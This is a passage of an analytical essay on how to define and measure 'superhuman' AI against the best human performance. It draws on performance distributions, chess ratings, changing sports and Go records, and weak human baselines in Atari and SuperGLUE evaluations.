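But the better-fitting of two curves can still fit badly. Among the researchers, the average misfit score was 44 trillion for the bell curve and 23,888 for the Pareto curve, and even the lower score indicates a very poor fit by the usual standards of that statistic. Lotka's law predicts that about 1,600 of the agricultural researchers would have ten or more papers, over three times the actual number. The count covers only five journals and less than a decade, though, which leaves little room for very long publication lists.

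In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), Joo, Aguinis and Bradley later tested seven curves instead of two, using 229 samples with about 625,000 people, including bank tellers, grocery checkers and call centre staff as well as film directors and athletes. They concluded that a curve with an exponential tail probably best described 75% of the samples. On an exponential curve, each fixed increase in output cuts the number of people who reach that level by the same factor. If one salesperson in ten sells more than 20 cars a month and one in a hundred sells more than 40, one in a thousand sells more than 60. On a Pareto curve, each doubling of output cuts the number of people by the same factor, so enormous results are much more common. Top performers in most occupations therefore seem to be further ahead than a bell curve predicts, but not as far ahead as a pure Pareto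 curve predicts.

### Output, fame and ability

In 2014 the psychologists Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied to O'Boyle and Aguinis that the shape of the performance curve depends on what researchers measure. O'Boyle and Aguinis had sensibly left out supervisors' ratings, because employers often tell supervisors to fit their ratings to a bell curve. But that left them with counts, and the distribution of counts can be lopsided even if the distribution of ability isn't.

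One reason is selection. Every Grammy nominee has at least one nomination, and some of the sports samples include only leading players, such as the top 1,000 baseball pitchers. If an ability follows a perfect bell curve and a list includes only people at least two standard deviations above average, most of them will be just over the cut-off. About 61% will be below the list's own average, and about 1.6% will be more than three of the list's standard deviations above it, compared with 0.1% on a full bell curve. In the three groups in the table, the share that far above average was 1.8% to 1.9%. Selection could therefore account for much of an elite group's lopsidedness.

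A long tail in scoring or in mistakes may partly reflect playing time, because the players who are on the field most have the most chances to do both. O'Boyle and Aguinis also counted failures, such as fielding errors in baseball and yellow cards in football, and the Pareto curve fitted better in all 17 samples. To reduce the effect of playing time, they looked at single teams in a single season. The Pareto curve still fitted better in 84 of 94 comparisons on scoring and similar measures, and for 52 of 67 teams on fouls and the like. But these samples were tiny, and playing time varies within a team too.

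Even when everyone has the same opportunities, output can exaggerate differences in ability. If a research project has eight stages and one scientist is 20% better than another at each, and the advantages multiply, the better scientist will produce 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, times as much.

Luck can make some people stand far above others of equal ability. If 1,000 equally able scientists each write ten papers, and the impact of each paper is drawn at random from a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a typical scientist's best paper will have three or four times the minimum impact. The best of all 10,000 papers will have over 100 times the minimum, so its author will seem far more able than the others.

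Joo and colleagues tried to distinguish such causes by the shape of the curve each produces. In their scheme, rare and unpredictable windfalls produce a pure Pareto curve. Success that leads to more success, as when a singer's fame brings more nominations, produces a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve. Steady differences in how fast people produce lead to an exponential tail. Since exponential tails were the most common, they inferred that steady differences usually matter most. This is indirect evidence, because they inferred the cause from the shape of the curve. A more direct test would be to follow the same people for years and check whether the stars of one period were still ahead in the next.

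The distinction between output and ability is especially important for AI, because a developer who runs a thousand copies of a model may get a thousand times the output even though no copy is any better. Anyone who measured the human peak in papers per year could call an AI superhuman at science just because it produced more papers.

### The best of how many?

The human peak depends on how many people try the task as well as on how talented they are. Suppose N people have abilities drawn independently from the same curve. The level that one person in N exceeds is a good guide to the best of them, since the chance that at least one of the N exceeds it is

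1 − (1 − 1/N)^N,

or about 63% when N is large. On a bell curve, that level is 3.09 standard deviations above average for a thousand people and 4.75 for a million. (The average height of the best in a million is slightly greater, at about 4.9.)

On a Pareto curve with a minimum of 1, the share of people above x is 1/x^α. Setting this share equal to 1/N gives x = N^(1/α), the level that one person in N exceeds. If α is 2, that level is √1,000, or about 32, for a thousand people and √1,000,000, or 1,000, for a million.

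| Curve | Level exceeded by 1 in 1,000 | Level exceeded by 1 in 1,000,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, average 100 and standard deviation 15 | 146 | 171 | 1.2 times |
| Exponential curve, average 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2 times |
| Pareto curve, exponent 2 and minimum 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 32 times |

How hard it is to beat the best human depends partly on how many people compete. If a million people play chess seriously and only a thousand play some obscure board game, then with the same spread of talent the chess champion will be about 1.7 standard deviations further above the average player. An AI that beats the champion of the obscure game has therefore met a lower standard. New benchmarks resemble the obscure game, because few people have ever tried them and nobody has made a career of them.

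The shape of the curve also determines how much the human peak depends on a single person. On a bell curve, the best of a million people leads the second best by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, so little would change if the champion retired. On a Pareto curve with exponent 2, the champion has a 50% chance of being at least 41% ahead of the runner-up, however many people take part. Fields with heavy tails are therefore much more exposed to the problem of the savant radiologist, whose retirement makes an AI superhuman overnight.

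### Twice the gap

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, describes a single copy of its fictional system Agent-5 as "twice as far beyond the best human genius" in AI research as the genius is beyond a typical scientist at a leading AI company (quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*). This is more precise than "much better", but it doesn't give the unit of distance.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, uses the gap between the best and median researchers to define a "superintelligent AI researcher". It measures that gap on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal ratios. If the best researcher is worth three median researchers, one gap is a factor of three, and a system two gaps above the best researcher is worth nine of the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a logarithmic scale because it fits the spread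 of researchers' abilities better than raw value does.

AI Futures Project kept the "twice the gap" rule in its later model, which it still used in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but changed the unit. At virtually all cognitive tasks, a superintelligence must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. The project measures the gap in several steps. First, imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths. Next, find the proportion p of these imaginary people whom the AI outperforms. Then convert p to a number of standard deviations s by asking how far along a bell curve someone would have to be to exceed that proportion. The AI qualifies when

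s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median)).

The median is at zero on this scale, so the AI must be three times as far from the median as the best human. If the best human is the best of a thousand researchers, at 3.09 standard deviations, the AI must reach 9.3, a level that only about one researcher in 10²⁰ would exceed. If the best human is the best of a million, the AI must reach 14.3, which about one in 5 × 10⁴⁵ would exceed.

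The definition would therefore be stricter in popular professions than in small ones. AI Futures Project deals with this by using the same imaginary population for every task. Its "median professional" is the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT had trained professionally for the task. It is unclear whether that means one year's candidates or everyone who has ever taken the exam, but the choice matters fairly little on a bell curve, where going from a million people to ten million raises the required level only from 14.3 to 15.6.

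This approach has an advantage over ordinary scores because it requires only a ranking and a population. Stretching or squeezing the scores on a test doesn't change who outperforms whom, so it doesn't change p or s.

Researchers can estimate an AI's percentile while some people still outperform it. Once it has passed everyone alive, they have to guess how many people in an imaginary larger population would be better, and the answer depends entirely on the assumed distribution of human ability. If human brains have a ceiling at some task and the AI is above it, nobody in a population of any size could match the AI, so p is 1 and s is infinite. An AI slightly above the ceiling would count as infinitely far beyond the best human, even if the practical difference were negligible.

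### Research taste

The most developed use of these units concerns "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Research taste is central to the forecasts because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over the coding of experiments first, after which progress depends more on which experiments the AI chooses.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's evidence about people comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked these friends how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for research taste alone.

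Eight friends are a very small sample, and they were guessing about companies that don't exist. The question was also about whole companies, where one person's good idea can help everyone, so the answers don't directly measure the difference between two people.

The meaning of "twice the gap" depends heavily on the unit. Suppose the median researcher's taste is worth 1 and the best researcher's is worth 3.25. In raw value, the gap is 2.25, so an AI two gaps above the best would be worth 3.25 + 4.5 = 7.75, or 2.4 times as much as the best human. On a logarithmic scale, it would be worth 3.25 × 3.25², or about 34, which is 10.6 times as much as the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the logarithmic multiple, rounded to 10, to forecast that going from an AI as good as the best researchers to a superintelligent one would increase the speed-up of AI research from 25 times to 250 times. With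 the raw multiple, the speed-up would increase only to about 60 times.

The difference between the logarithmic scale and raw value grows with the gap between the median human and the best. One participant in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a forum discussion of the scenario, guesses that the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse than the best at using computing power. On the logarithmic scale, an AI two such gaps above the best employee would be 100 times as good, which the participant calls quite aggressive but plausible. In raw value, it would be 2.8 times as good.

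The later AI Futures Model measures research taste in human standard deviations. It assumes that taste is lognormally distributed and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each further 3.1 standard deviations multiplies taste by 3.7 again. In the model, an AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute, a combined measure of computing power and software efficiency, grows by a given factor. AI Futures Project estimated this rate from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

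Under these assumptions, an AI at 9.3 standard deviations would have about 51 (3.7³) times the median researcher's taste. An informal survey of 12 people somewhat supports the exponential pattern among humans, because the estimated gain per standard deviation was about the same near the top as over the whole upper half. Nobody has evidence on whether the pattern holds at 9.3 standard deviations. The model includes a limit on taste, so growth eventually slows.

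Kokotajlo and Lifland also speculate that with a thousand or a million Earths, somebody would have perhaps ten times the research taste of today's best humans. This is much more than their group's later lognormal curve implies. If today's best researcher is the best of a million people, the best of a thousand such populations would be 6.0 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.75, and would have only 1.7 times the taste. The best of a million such populations would have 2.6 times the taste. Getting a factor of ten from a thousand Earths would require a heavier tail, such as that of a Pareto curve with an exponent of 3. The survey's questions were only about people within existing companies, so its results aren't enough to tell which curve is right that far out.

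### Chess as a test

Chess is a good test for the "twice the gap" rule because it has a well-established rating scale and engines that are clearly superhuman. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 10^(d/400) points for every point the opponent scores, with a draw worth half a point to each. A 400-point lead therefore predicts a score ratio of ten to one.

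In 2025 a typical serious chess player had a rating of about 1500, the best human had 2837, and the best engines had about 3700. The engine's lead over the best human is 863 points, for an expected score of about 144 to 1. The best human's lead over the serious player is 1,337 points, for an expected score of about 2,200 to 1. In rating points, the engine's lead is only 0.65 times the human gap (863 ÷ 1,337), so the clearest example of superhuman AI falls well short of twice the gap.

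A different median changes the result. If the "median professional" is a player rated 2500, who could plausibly make a living from chess, the human gap shrinks to 337 points and the engine's lead is 2.6 times that gap. The lead is twice the gap when the median is about 2405, close to the 2400 required for the title of international master. Under AI Futures Project's definition of the median professional, the result in rating points would therefore depend on whether an average SAT candidate with professional chess training would become roughly an international master. That seems unlikely, but nobody has tested it by training a random sample of SAT candidates.

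The unit matters even more. Instead of a rating, give each player a strength equal to 10^(rating/400). The expected share of the points for player A against player B is then

strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B).

This is the Elo formula in another form, so the two scales predict the same result for every game. But on the strength scale, with the 1500 player as the median, the engine's lead is about 143 times the human gap, compared with 0.65 times on the Elo scale. No chess result could favor one ratio over the other, because both come from the same predictions.

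Standard deviations based on rarity don't settle the size of the engine's lead either. Suppose the best human is the best of a million trained players whose median rating is 1500. If their ratings follow a bell curve, the engine's lead is again 0.65 times the human gap. If ratings above the median fall off exponentially instead, players as strong as the engine would be less rare, and the lead would be only 0.31 times the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never equal the top engines. If that is true of every possible human, the lead is infinite by this measure.

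| Unit | Median player's rating | Engine's lead as a multiple of the human gap | At least twice the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points | 1500 | 0.65 | No |
| Rating points | 2500 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Strength, 10^(rating/400) | 1500 | 143 | Yes |
| Rarity, bell curve | 1500 | 0.65 | No |
| Rarity, exponential tail | 1500 | 0.31 | No |
| Rarity, if no human could play as well | Any | Infinite | Yes |

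All these figures depend on placing human and engine ratings on one scale, which is doubtful. Human ratings come from games against other humans, and engine ratings from games against other engines. Games within a group determine only the differences between its members, so adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction for games between engines. Top players rarely play serious games against engines on equal terms, so little evidence links the two groups. If the engine's true rating against humans were 200 points lower, it would still lead the best human by 0.50 times the human gap in rating points and 44 times the gap on the strength scale. If it were 200 points higher, the lead would be 0.80 times the gap in rating points and 454 times on the strength scale.

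### What could justify a scale

The engine ranks above the best human in every version of the chess calculation, because that comparison depends only on order. How far above depends on the scale. Rescaling can change the ratio of two gaps from less than one to more than a hundred without changing who beats whom, so anyone who uses that ratio as a threshold needs a reason for choosing one scale over the others.

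Accurate prediction is a good reason to prefer Elo ratings to an arbitrary points system. But several scales can predict equally well, as the strength scale shows, and people often choose between them for convenience. They can predict results by subtracting Elo ratings or by dividing strengths, and neither calculation makes the distances on one scale more real than those on the other.

A better justification uses a quantity that already has meaningful units, such as time, money or the number of people needed. One could ask how many median researchers it would take to match the AI's work in a month, or how much longer the best human would need to do as well. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of ten for research taste is such a quantity because it means making the same progress with a tenth of the experimental resources. Researchers could test such a claim by giving people and AIs different budgets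 and comparing the results.

The size of a gap can still depend on the resource used to measure it. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right about Carlsen, no amount of extra study would close his gap with the engine, but removing some of the engine's pieces at the start of a game could. The gap would then be infinite when measured in study time but finite when measured in pieces.

The resource used to measure the distance should therefore depend on why someone wants to know it. The natural unit is months of ordinary research progress per calendar month for someone worried that AI will speed up its own development, and cost per finished job for an employer deciding whether to replace staff. Proposals to limit how far AI may exceed human ability would need a similar unit, tied to a particular risk, to give the limit a definite meaning.

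## How the best human performance changes with era and tools

A threshold based on the best human performance is stable only if that performance stays roughly constant. Small changes hardly matter where AI is far ahead, as in chess, but they matter a lot where AI and people perform at similar levels.

### Athletics records

Athletics offers some of the best evidence, because seconds and metres are the same today as in 1896. *The Citius End* (Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues, 2008) analysed 3,263 world records set since the first modern Olympics and found that records improve quickly at first, then level off towards a limit. It estimates that records stood at 75% of their limits in 1896 and had reached 99% by 2008. If the gap between records and their limits had shrunk by a constant percentage each year, it would have halved about every 24 years.

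The human peak in athletics now seems to barely move, but the estimated limit depends on the curve the researchers chose. *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* describes an earlier forecast based on a straight line through the 100-metre records, which implied that someone would eventually run the race in zero seconds. Curves that level off give more sensible forecasts, but they produce impossible results when extended back before 1900. Berthelot and colleagues also fitted separate curves to successive periods, but we can't tell from the latest curve whether a new training method will start another period.

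A record can also last for reasons unrelated to human limits. *Sex differences in elite track and field performances* lists the world records in six events as of March 2024. All six women's records were set between 1983 and 1988, before drug testing outside competitions began in 1989. Five of the six men's records were set in 2009 or later. If the human peak is defined as the best performance ever recorded, it doesn't fall when a champion retires, but it may be a performance that nobody can match under today's rules.

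### Baseball's missing .400 hitters

A baseball player's batting average is the share of official attempts that end in a safe hit, so a .400 hitter succeeds 40% of the time. In the American and National Leagues, nobody has hit .400 over a full season since 1941. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that .400 hitting disappeared because everyone got better, not because hitters got worse.

The Star Tribune (1996) reported Gould's finding that the overall batting average had stayed near .260 throughout the game's history while the differences between players shrank. Pitchers and fielders improved along with hitters, so the average barely changed. SABR's *Can Stephen Jay Gould’s theory explain why there were no batting Triple* explains that as skills improved and teams could choose from more talented players, more of them came close to the limit of human ability, which left less room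 for anyone to stand out.

A small reduction in spread can make extreme results much rarer. If batting averages follow a bell curve with a mean of .260 and a standard deviation of .040, about one player in 4,300 will hit .400. If the standard deviation falls to .030, only about one in 650,000 will.

The best performers can therefore become less exceptional while getting better. This is a problem for definitions that use the gap between the best and the median, such as AI Futures Project's "twice the gap", because the threshold can fall even as people improve. Suppose the best person scores 100 on some test and the median professional scores 60. To be two gaps above the best, an AI must score 180. If the best person improves to 105 and the median to 85, the AI needs only 145.

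*Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling* (Yan, Burgos and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to separate talent from era. It ranks the players in each season and matches them to the most talented people in that year's estimated pool of potential players. To get a high talent score, a player has to stand far above his contemporaries and come from a large pool. Ty Cobb's batting average in 1911 was higher than Tony Gwynn's in 1997, but Gwynn gets the higher talent score. Barry Bonds and Willie Mays rank above Babe Ruth on overall value.

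These rankings depend on the estimated size of the talent pool and assume that talent is distributed the same way in every era. A threshold also requires a different comparison, because an AI has to beat what people actually do, including any gains from modern coaching, rather than what they might have done in another century.

### Grading old chess games

Chess games are recorded move by move, so a computer can grade a game from 1886 by the same standard as one played last week. In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) graded 14 world champions this way, using more than 37,000 positions, mostly from title matches. They measured error as the difference between a chess engine's value for its own best move and its value for the champion's move. If the best move would leave a player 0.5 of a pawn ahead and the chosen move leaves him 0.4 ahead, the error is 0.1.

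José Raúl Capablanca, world chess champion from 1921 to 1927, had the lowest average error. But he preferred simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik, the champion in 2006, came first.

The engine, Crafty, was arguably weaker than some of the champions it graded. Guid and Bratko argued that its small errors would cancel out over thousands of positions. Their later paper, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, added that if the rankings hold at different search depths, a stronger engine would probably not change them much. However, averaging removes random errors, and would not remove any consistent preference the engine had for one style of play.

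Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a stronger engine and considered the other available moves as well, because a good move is easier to find when it is clearly better than the rest. They built a statistical model of how players at each Elo rating choose between moves. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, then turned the model's results into ratings with the formula

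rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected error.

The expected error is the average loss per move, in adjusted pawns, that the model predicts for a player on one fixed set of positions. An expected error of 0.0572, for example, gives a rating of about 2689. Because the formula uses only moves, it also works for games played before Elo ratings existed.

| Games | Rating based on moves |
|---|---|
| Howard Staunton against Pierre de Saint-Amant, 1840s | 1899 |
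| Paul Morphy's 59 most important games, mostly 1850s | 2344 |
| New York 1927, all players | 2580 |
| Capablanca at New York 1927 | 2936 |
| Garry Kasparov at Linares 1993 | 2813 |
| Kasparov at Linares 1994 | 2481 |
| Bilbao 2010, all players | 2906 |

Chess performance has risen over the long run, but it varies a lot between single tournaments. Kasparov's rating fell by 332 points between two visits to the same event. If the human peak means the best single tournament, Capablanca may have set a level in 1927 that few have reached since, but the highest level a player has sustained is probably much more recent. The definition allows either reading, so anyone who uses it has to specify how long the performance must last.

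Regan and Haworth also found that players with the same official rating chose moves of about the same quality in the 1970s, the 1990s and the 2000s, so official ratings from those periods are comparable. In the 1970s only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov were rated above 2700, but Regan and colleagues counted 45 players at or above that level around 2011. World champions have had ratings of around 2800 since Fischer's time. The highest ratings changed much less than the number of players close to them, as we would expect from Gould's argument.

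The best human chess rating has been stable enough to use as a threshold, because it has changed by far less than the 863 points that separated the best engines from the best human in 2025. Its changes could have affected whether engines counted as superhuman only around 2000, when the best engines and the best humans were closely matched.

Chess also shows that the tool used to measure play can become outdated. The formula gives perfect play a rating of 3571, but the best engines now have ratings of about 3700. Although the two scales may not match exactly, an engine from 2007 is probably not reliable for measuring play at that level.

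### Eminence in reference works

No program can grade a symphony or a scientific theory, so historiometricians, who study historical achievement statistically, have often used fame instead. In the 19th century, Francis Galton judged eminence from biographical reference works and obituaries. In 1903, the psychologist James McKeen Cattell ranked a thousand people by how much space several biographical dictionaries gave them. Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* (2003) used a similar method to score leading figures in the arts and sciences from 1 to 100 within each field. Combining many reference works reduces the influence of any one editor's taste.

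But it can't correct a bias that the editors share. They may give too much space to recent people whose importance is still uncertain, and Murray stopped at 1950 partly for this reason. Cattell's dictionaries were English, French, German and American, so they favoured people famous in those countries. Women are scarce in all such rankings because editors overlooked some and universities and academies shut most out.

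If editors overlook a great mathematician, the true human peak is higher than the record suggests. But if a university never admits her, she may never do the work, and the peak itself is lower than it could have been. A society that educates more people can therefore raise the peak without any change in the distribution of talent.

Fame is also a poor guide to how well somebody would perform a task now. An encyclopedia rightly gives Isaac Newton more space than a present-day physics student because he changed the field more, but the student can solve problems that Newton could not. Influence on a field would be the relevant measure for an AI threshold only if the concern were historic discoveries, and editors may need decades to recognise those.

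### Fewer geniuses or harder problems

One well-known argument, the economist Benjamin Jones's "burden of knowledge", suggests that the best individual achievements in science may be getting smaller. As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it, so they must study for longer or specialise more narrowly and rely on teams. Jones found in American patent records that inventors were getting older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

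In *Scientific genius is extinct* (2013), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that science may no longer produce geniuses like Galileo, Newton, Darwin and Einstein. He used "genius" to mean more than high intelligence. In an interview for PopSci's *Are We Running Out Of Scientific Geniuses?*, he described geniuses as people whose surprising ideas are "not a mere extension of what is already known".

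Simonton hoped he was wrong and said a physicist could show it with a "theory of everything" that unified the four fundamental forces, made surprising and testable predictions, and needed few assumptions. Simonton (2016) added that the theory should also force extensive changes to introductory textbooks, not only graduate ones.

Scientific American's *Is the age of scientific genius over?* replied that the claim combines two questions, whether geniuses still exist and whether they can still make discoveries of that kind. Jones's argument fits the second question. Someone with Einstein's ability might achieve less today because the easier discoveries are gone. Gould's argument offers another explanation, that a brilliant scientist stands out less when many others are excellent.

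The two arguments show that "the best human scientist" can mean the most capable person or the person with the greatest discovery, and that these standards can move in opposite directions. They don't show that scientists have become less able. Training and instruments make scientists more capable, but their greatest discoveries may become less important as the remaining problems get harder. If no discovery as important as Darwin's remains, an AI could not make one even if it were better than every living scientist.

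### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, AI itself changed how well the best humans play. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It graded the first 60 moves of each game with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. For each position, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after its own preferred move and after the player's move. The move's score was 100 minus the difference, so a move that reduced the chance of winning from 55% to 52% scored 97.

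The quality of human Go moves was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and superhuman programs became available the next year. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points each. A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so the improvement raises the chance of beating an opponent who has not improved by roughly 18 percentage points.

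Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody had played before. These moves began to come earlier in the game, and they improved by about 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as ordinary moves. Before 2016 they were about 0.6 points worse than ordinary moves, and afterwards only about 0.1 points worse.

Shin and colleagues found evidence that players did more than memorise the computer's moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although almost every game had reached a new sequence by move 21. So did moves played just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line. When the researchers added 600,000 AI moves to the historical record, so that human copies of them would no longer count as original, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

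Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the improvement. KataGo's evaluations are not a neutral measure, however, because players who study with similar programs may come to favour the same moves. The study also has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, though the timing makes a coincidence unlikely. It covers professionals in general, so it doesn't show how much the very best improved.

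Someone who measured professional Go in 2015 would have had 65 years of evidence that the standard was stable, but the measurement would have been out of date within about three years. Long stability in other fields may be equally misleading if people in those fields start learning from AI.

Using AI can also make people worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after clinics in Poland introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors detected precancerous growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it than before. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than those who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead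 of answers largely avoided the harm.

Neither study tested the best people in a field. A champion who studies with AI may improve while a professional who delegates work to it gets worse. In that case, the best human performance would rise while typical performance fell.

### Whether a person using AI counts as human

Go professionals learn from AI but play without it, so most people would still call their performance human. Regan and colleagues take a similar view of chess. They answer the objection that Karpov would have played 50 to 100 points better with modern databases by saying that they are concerned only with the quality of the moves, wherever the knowledge behind them came from.

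If people may use the AI being tested during the task, it can outperform them only when they wrongly overrule it. This is true however capable the AI becomes. Suppose an AI scores 90 on a test and the best person scores 70 alone. With access to the AI, that person can copy its answers and also score 90.

Comparing the new system with people who use earlier tools avoids this problem. It shows what the system can do that people could not already do with those tools.

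### Three ways to fix the standard

There are three main ways to choose the date and conditions for the human peak. Suppose the best person scored 70 on a test in 2020 without AI. Today the best unaided person scores 65, because fewer people practise the skill, and the best person using last year's AI scores 85.

| Standard | Score to beat | Is an AI that scores 67 superhuman? | Is an AI that scores 80 superhuman? |
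|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in 2020 | 70 | No | Yes |
| Best unaided person today | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| Best person today with last year's AI | 85 | No | No |

Using the best human performance as of a fixed date gives the most stable threshold. Once an AI has crossed it, later changes in people cannot reverse the result, which is useful in a law or a company policy. Genewein and colleagues do something similar when they limit their imaginary team of experts to the technology of 2010. But somebody must have measured or recorded the performance at the time. Researchers can still grade a chess game from 1927 because the moves survive, but they can't give a new test to programmers as they were in 2010. A fixed threshold also becomes less informative each year about what an AI could do to people who have since improved.

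Testing unaided people who are alive now is easier, and it lets an AI and its human competitors attempt the same task. "Unaided" still needs a definition, since a mathematician without paper would not be a useful comparison. The main drawback is that an AI can become superhuman because people stop practising. That decline still matters for oversight, because if nobody can check an AI's work without relying on AI, it makes little difference whether the AI improved or people got worse.

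Comparing an AI with people who have the best earlier tools is the most relevant test of how much the AI adds. If a criminal with last year's model can do something dangerous, a new model that can do the same thing alone may add less danger than a comparison with an unaided person suggests. But this standard rises with every release. If each year's AI is 5% better than people using the previous year's tools, no single step looks large, yet the total gain after ten years is 63%. The standard is also expensive to apply, because evaluators must find experts who are good at both the task and the tools.

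Whether to test people with or without AI tools depends on the purpose, but either result is more useful if it is kept fixed. A regulator could measure the best people both ways in 2026 and use the two scores as permanent reference points. Later tests of people would then show whether an AI's position relative to them changed because the AI's performance changed or because people's did.

### Rediscovering general relativity

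Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that instead limits the AI's knowledge to that of an earlier era. In IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), he suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He regards this as a test of AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans.

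The test has an unusually clear standard. It compares the AI with one of the greatest individual achievements and gives the AI roughly the knowledge that was available to Einstein. Ordinary tests of scientific creativity can't easily separate discovery from recall, because the training data of modern models includes accounts of the discoveries.

Early attempts to get AI to make breakthroughs like Einstein's have mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which draws on a report in *Nature*. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and showed it evidence that had led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Usually, though,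 it imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

Another team, including the computer scientist Nick Levine, trained a model on text from before 1930. It could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents often have wrong dates and digital collections mix in later material. So if a model trained on text from before general relativity derived the theory correctly, it might have learned it from later text that leaked into its training data.

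A failure is also hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a historical model may fail because it is weak in general. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models of any kind can derive consequences from assumptions but are "structurally incapable" of the leap from sparse evidence to new assumptions, which general relativity required. This is a position paper, and the failure of small historical models only weakly supports a claim about all language models. 张 also reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, saw a genuine conceptual advance in an AI's refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, although the refutation combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

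The test is a very demanding and very narrow threshold. Almost no human could pass it, so failing it doesn't show that an AI is below human level at science. An AI that passed would have matched the best human performance on one problem, but might still be poor at planning an experiment or persuading a colleague.

Developers can try to remove everything after 1911 from the training data, but the people who run the test still know the answer, which can influence the hints they choose. Hla's model received a version of the lift thought experiment, which Einstein had to think of himself, in which someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration.

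## How evaluations test AI against top human performers

Hassabis's test would compare an AI with Einstein. Most evaluations use people who are easier to recruit, such as crowdworkers, students or professionals who answer an advertisement, and they may perform far below the best humans.

### Atari, reading tests and the bar exam

In 2015 DeepMind's program DQN learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen alone. Researchers graded DQN and its successors on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human games tester scores 100%, but the tester had practised each game for only about two hours. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde put the world records for 58 games on the same scale in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). The median record scored about 4,400%, so a typical record-holder's lead over random play was about 44 times the tester's.

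Rainbow, one of the best programs of the time, had a median score of about 200%. When Toromanoff and colleagues counted the world record as 100% instead, Rainbow's median fell below 5%. It beat the record in none of the 58 games when play was limited to five minutes, in one when the limit was thirty minutes, and in three with no limit. The limit matters because in some games a good program never loses, so its score grows until play is stopped. Human record-holders had often played for hours. The comparison was unfair to Rainbow in one respect. The software repeated the previous move a quarter of the time to keep programs from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, and no record-holder had played under that handicap.

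Programs have improved a lot since then. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human tester in all 57 games of the standard set, and in 2023, Fan and colleagues reported that their agent had broken 24 human world records in these games. So an agent could beat the tester at every game and still fall short of the human record in more than half of them.

Tests of reading had a similar problem. SuperGLUE is a set of ten English comprehension tasks, and by 2023 the leading programs beat its human baseline on six. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) found that most of the human scores came from crowdworkers, who earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one task. The programs answered every test question, while people answered a small sample, as little as 3% on one task.

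Some of the official answers were also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A careful reader would be marked wrong, but a program can score higher if it has learned the quirks of the answer key from thousands of training examples.

The human score also depended on how researchers combined people's answers. On most tasks they took a majority vote among several workers, but on one they averaged individual scores. Suppose five workers each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Their average is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A program that scores 90% would therefore be above the human level if researchers averaged the scores and below it if they used the majority vote.

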